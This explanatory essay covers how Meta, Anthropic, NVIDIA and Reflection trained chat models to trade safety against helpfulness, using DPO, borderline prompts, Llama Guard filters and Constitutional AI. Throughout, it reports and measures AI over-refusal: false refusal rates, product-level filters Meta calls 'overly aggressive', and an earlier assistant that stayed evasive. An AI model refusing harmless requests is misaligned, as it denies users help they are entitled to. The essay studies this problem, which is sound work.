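For the last stage of each round, Meta used direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same goal as PPO with a KL penalty: to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting policy. For any given reward, the policy that best meets this goal has a known form. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rearranging this formula gives the reward that a policy's own probabilities imply:

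implied reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels when one implied reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the usual pairwise loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected))

Each log-ratio is the logarithm in the first formula. Meta set β to 0.1. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen response about 150 times as likely and the rejected one about 1/150 as likely, the log-ratios become 5 and −5. Their difference is 10, multiplying it by β gives 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

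The policy can also lower this loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. To prevent this, Meta added a second term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability.

DPO has no scores for a gating rule to choose between, so the annotator's ranking determines whether training favors answering or refusing. If the annotator prefers the recipe for Christmas crack to a refusal, training favors the recipe, and the opposite ranking favors the refusal. This method doesn't require tagging the prompt, but it does require the annotator to rank the responses correctly.

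DPO also learns only from collected pairs, whereas in PPO a reward model can score whatever the policy writes. A policy trained with DPO may keep refusing a type of harmless request that none of the pairs resemble, so the choice of prompts matters more.

Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but chose DPO for two reasons unrelated to refusals. Meta found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on tests of whether a model follows precise instructions.

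### Balancing safety and helpfulness through the data

Meta judged Llama 3's safety training by two measures. The violation rate is how often a model breaks the safety policy, and the false refusal rate is how often it wrongly refuses a harmless prompt. The developers used these rates as targets, not as rewards for the policy. They trained models on different data mixtures, measured both rates, and adjusted the mixture.

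Llama 2-Chat's training had no equivalent of the second measure. Meta counted false refusals in 2023, but only after noticing that some of its models had become more cautious.

To reduce false refusals in Llama 3, Meta added training examples that give helpful answers to borderline prompts, which closely resemble adversarial ones. Meta's tests, for example, include an adversarial prompt from a user who wants to hack voting machines and a borderline one from a user who wants to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Training on both kinds should stop a model from refusing just because a prompt contains a word such as "steal", the fault that Röttger and colleagues suspected in Llama 2-Chat. Meta used a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas.

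Meta used these examples in both the imitation stage and the DPO stage. In DPO, it found that the model learned most effectively from pairs whose two responses were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning that their numerical representations had almost nothing in common. A full answer and a refusal might be closer to orthogonal than two differently worded refusals. By contrast, 82% of Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2 had paired two safe responses or two unsafe ones.

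The company also concluded from extensive experiments that the quality of safety data matters more than the quantity. Its human annotators made mistakes and were inconsistent, especially where the policy was subtle, so it built AI tools to help check their work. It wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals, rewrote older safety examples to match, and trained a classifier to assess the tone of safe responses. In the rest of the data, it limited the share of examples with overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize".

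The best mixture depended on the size of the model. The 8-billion-parameter version needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter version to be about as safe, and Meta found it harder to balance the two error rates in smaller models. Larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. Anthropic had similarly found that large preference models were less sensitive to the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Meta therefore prepared different safety mixtures for different sizes, whereas it had trained the smaller Llama 2-Chat models on answers selected from the largest one.

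### What Meta reported about refusals

When Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, it announced that improvements in post-training had "substantially reduced false refusal rates". The sentence gives no figure and attributes the reduction to post-training as a whole.

Outside tests support the claim. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 70B refused far fewer safe prompts than Llama 2 70B, but it also accepted far more toxic ones.

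This improvement is not evidence that the second reward model caused the refusals, because Meta also replaced PPO, added borderline examples, rewrote its refusals and trained a much more capable base model between the two generations. Still, Meta greatly reduced over-refusal without a separate helpfulness score to counter a safety score.

Meta's own tests of Llama 3 used more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language, some adversarial and some borderline. Its borderline set for Llama 2 had only 210 prompts. Meta also broadened its definition of a false refusal to include any case where a model declines to help even though a plausible, safe response exists, so refusing outright can be a mistake even when part of the request is risky.

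Meta reports that the 405-billion-parameter model had a much lower violation rate than a rival open model, but a higher false refusal rate. Meta withheld the competitors' names because outsiders cannot reproduce results from its internal tests. It calls the overall result a solid balance between helpfulness and safety.

### A separate safety model outside the training

Meta still had a separate model for judging safety, but it now ran alongside the finished assistant. Meta trained Llama Guard 3, a version of Llama 3 8B, to classify text as safe or unsafe. A developer can use it to check the user's prompt, the assistant's response, or both. The developer can also choose which kinds of harm it checks for, and might filter sexual content but allow medical advice. Nobody can adjust a reward model's influence in this way after training.

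Meta measured how each kind of filter changed the two error rates of the 405-billion-parameter model:

| Language | Prompt filter: violations | Prompt filter: false refusals | Response filter: violations | Response filter: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% | +95% | −75% | +25% |
| French | −38% | +27% | −45% | +4% |
| German | −57% | +32% | −60% | +14% |
| Hindi | −54% | +60% | −54% | +14% |
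| Italian | −34% | +27% | −34% | +5% |
| Portuguese | −51% | +35% | −57% | +13% |
| Spanish | −41% | +26% | −50% | +10% |
| Thai | −43% | +37% | −39% | +8% |

These changes are relative, so if the assistant alone wrongly refused 4% of English prompts, the prompt filter would raise that to about 8% and the response filter would raise it to 5%. The two filters prevented similar numbers of violations, but the response filter caused far fewer false refusals in every language.

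Meta's 2023 gating rule checked both the prompt, through a tag, and the response, through the 0.15 threshold. The Llama Guard results suggest that the tag was more likely than the threshold to cause over-refusal. However, those results concern filters on a finished model, and a policy in training can adapt to how it is scored. OpenAI drew a similar lesson about checking prompts when it moved from judging requests to judging responses for GPT-5.

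### Llama 4: rewards not disclosed

Meta changed its method again for Llama 4. According to its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta did a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then a small amount of DPO. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of the public information, lists the same stages.

Meta found that too much fine-tuning or DPO could restrict what the model explored during reinforcement learning and make it less accurate, especially in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta removed more than half of its fine-tuning data as too easy, and 95% of the data for Behemoth, the largest model. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly used the current model to filter out easy prompts. It then used DPO to fix remaining problems with response quality.

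Online reinforcement learning requires a score for each new response, so Meta could have used a gating rule like the one from 2023 at this stage. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but conversation and safety usually need a reward model or another judge. Meta explains how it chose its prompts, but not what scored the responses or whether safety had its own score. Its only comment on safety training is that it used "the right level of safety data at each stage". It is therefore unclear from the announcement whether Meta kept a single reward model, returned to two, or used something else.

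The refusal figures that Meta published for Llama 4 concern debated political and social topics. The model refused less than 2% of prompts on these topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta also tested whether the model refused one side of a debate more often than the other, and reports unequal refusals on less than 1% of a set of debated questions. Meta presents these results as progress on political bias. They don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request to kill a Linux process.

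### Muse Spark: refusals by the model and by the product

In April 2026, Meta published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which describes how it tested the first of its Muse models before release. The model runs the Meta AI assistant. The report gives detailed refusal figures that distinguish the model from the product built around it, which has extra defenses.

Meta counted a reply to a harmless request as a false refusal if it contained an explicit phrase such as "I cannot help with that", even if the system then offered something else. The tests included harmless cybersecurity requests, 1,263 prompts from OR-Bench's standard set, and the harmless part of AgentHarm, a test of assistants that carry out tasks with tools. Meta AI has an Instant mode and a Thinking mode, which reasons for longer.

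| System | Cybersecurity, chat | Cybersecurity, tasks with tools | OR-Bench | AgentHarm, harmless part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 11.0% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| Meta AI Instant | 30.3% | 34.7% | 11.2% | – |
| Meta AI Thinking | 17.6% | 27.2% | 5.1% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.7% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 6.9% |

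Meta concludes that the Muse Spark model has learned a reasonable boundary between harmless and harmful requests, but that the defenses in the Meta AI product may be "overly aggressive", particularly on cybersecurity. The gap in refusal rates is largest for cybersecurity tasks that involve tools, where Meta AI Thinking refused 27.2% of harmless requests and the model alone refused 4.3%. On OR-Bench, however, Meta AI Thinking refused less often than the model alone.

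The same separation mattered in 2023, when removing the default system prompt eliminated about half of Llama 2-Chat's refusals on XSTest. In both cases, part of the excessive caution users experienced came from something the company had added outside the model, so no choice of reward models would have removed it.

Muse Spark's 8.0% on OR-Bench is also higher than the 2.2% that Cui and colleagues reported for Llama 3 70B. Meta used a small sample of the prompts and may have counted refusals differently, so the gap is not a reliable measure of change. But it does not support the idea that Meta's models have refused less with each generation.

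A refusal rate depends partly on the policy behind it, and some of Meta AI's refusals are deliberate. Biosecurity experts judged that an assistant should refuse 63 questions in a virology test because the answers could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Meta AI refused 86.7% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 47.6%, GPT-5.4 refused 8.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 2.2%. Meta counts its refusals of these questions as successes, although a researcher with a legitimate reason to ask might call them false refusals.

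### Muse Glimmer: safety rewards mentioned again

Meta released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it has 30 billion parameters and a license that lets anyone run it on their own computer. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists a "Safety RL" stage that used "safety-specific reward signals" to penalize policy violations and reward helpful responses to legitimate requests.

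So Meta again used rewards designed for safety, though they may not have come from a second reward model. They could have come from a classifier, a set of written rules, or a general judge with safety instructions. The description also leaves open how Meta combined them with its other rewards.

Unlike Llama 2-Chat's safety reward model, Muse Glimmer's safety rewards also favor helping with legitimate requests, so a needless refusal should lose reward during safety training itself. OpenAI's rule-based safety score also favored helping with such requests.

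Muse Glimmer also learned much of its behavior from Muse Spark. Verdict, a technology news site, reports that in the first phase of training Meta used logit distillation, which teaches a smaller model to match a larger one's probabilities for each next token. After fine-tuning, Meta combined reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a larger model typically corrects responses the smaller one has written. Muse Glimmer may therefore have inherited some of its refusals from Muse Spark, and testing the finished model would not show which came from its own safety rewards.

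### Anthropic changed the labels and kept one model

Eight months after describing its first assistant, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which addressed over-caution by replacing the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. The language model judged responses by about ten written principles. Anthropic still used a single preference model.

In the first of the method's two stages, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, criticizes its answer and rewrites it. For example, when a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model first recommends an app. Asked to find what is harmful in that answer, it replies that hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy. The rewritten answer advises against hacking and mentions possible legal trouble. Anthropic repeated this process with principles picked at random, then trained a new model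 to give the final rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the new model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model reads them along with one of the principles and answers a multiple-choice question about which response is better. Anthropic trained a preference model on these labels and the human helpfulness labels, and calls it a "hybrid".

Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. A second reward model would not have solved this if trained on the same crowdworker labels, which favored evasive responses. Anthropic also wanted to change the assistant's objective without collecting new human labels. If the responses are too cautious, developers can rewrite a principle that the model uses to compare pairs of responses, then have it label the pairs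 again.

This approach depends on a language model judging responses well enough. Anthropic tested this on 438 pairs of responses, about half of which it wrote to be difficult. In some of the difficult pairs, the worse response was harmless but evasive. Language models that reasoned before choosing came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match them.

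Anthropic could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It used only AI labels for harmlessness because it wanted to show that the technique worked, so the paper does not establish that this combination is best. The experiments also used research models, so they are not evidence of how Anthropic has since rewarded its commercial Claude models.

### NVIDIA and Reflection

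OpenAI kept separate helpfulness and safety scores for GPT-5 and multiplied them. Two recent reports on open models describe using a single judge for at least part of the training.

NVIDIA describes three stages of post-training in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It first fine-tuned the model on example responses. It then used reinforcement learning, training at once on all the tasks whose answers a program can verify. Finally, it used RLHF with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement instead of only producing a number. NVIDIA credits this last stage with improving the model's results on chat tests.

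The reward model has 235 billion parameters, according to its name, while Nemotron 3 Nano, the model it trained, has 31.6 billion. NVIDIA released the reward model publicly, so anyone with enough computing power can check whether it scores a recipe for Christmas crack higher than a refusal. Lambert had wanted this kind of access in 2023.

The company Reflection also used a single judge in the safety training of Beam, its first open model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over types of harm and turns of conversation. Reflection compared Beam with the open models with the best trade-offs between the two rates, and found that Beam stopped the largest share of harmful requests. But using one judge for both goals did not eliminate over-refusal, since Beam still failed to comply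 with some harmless requests.
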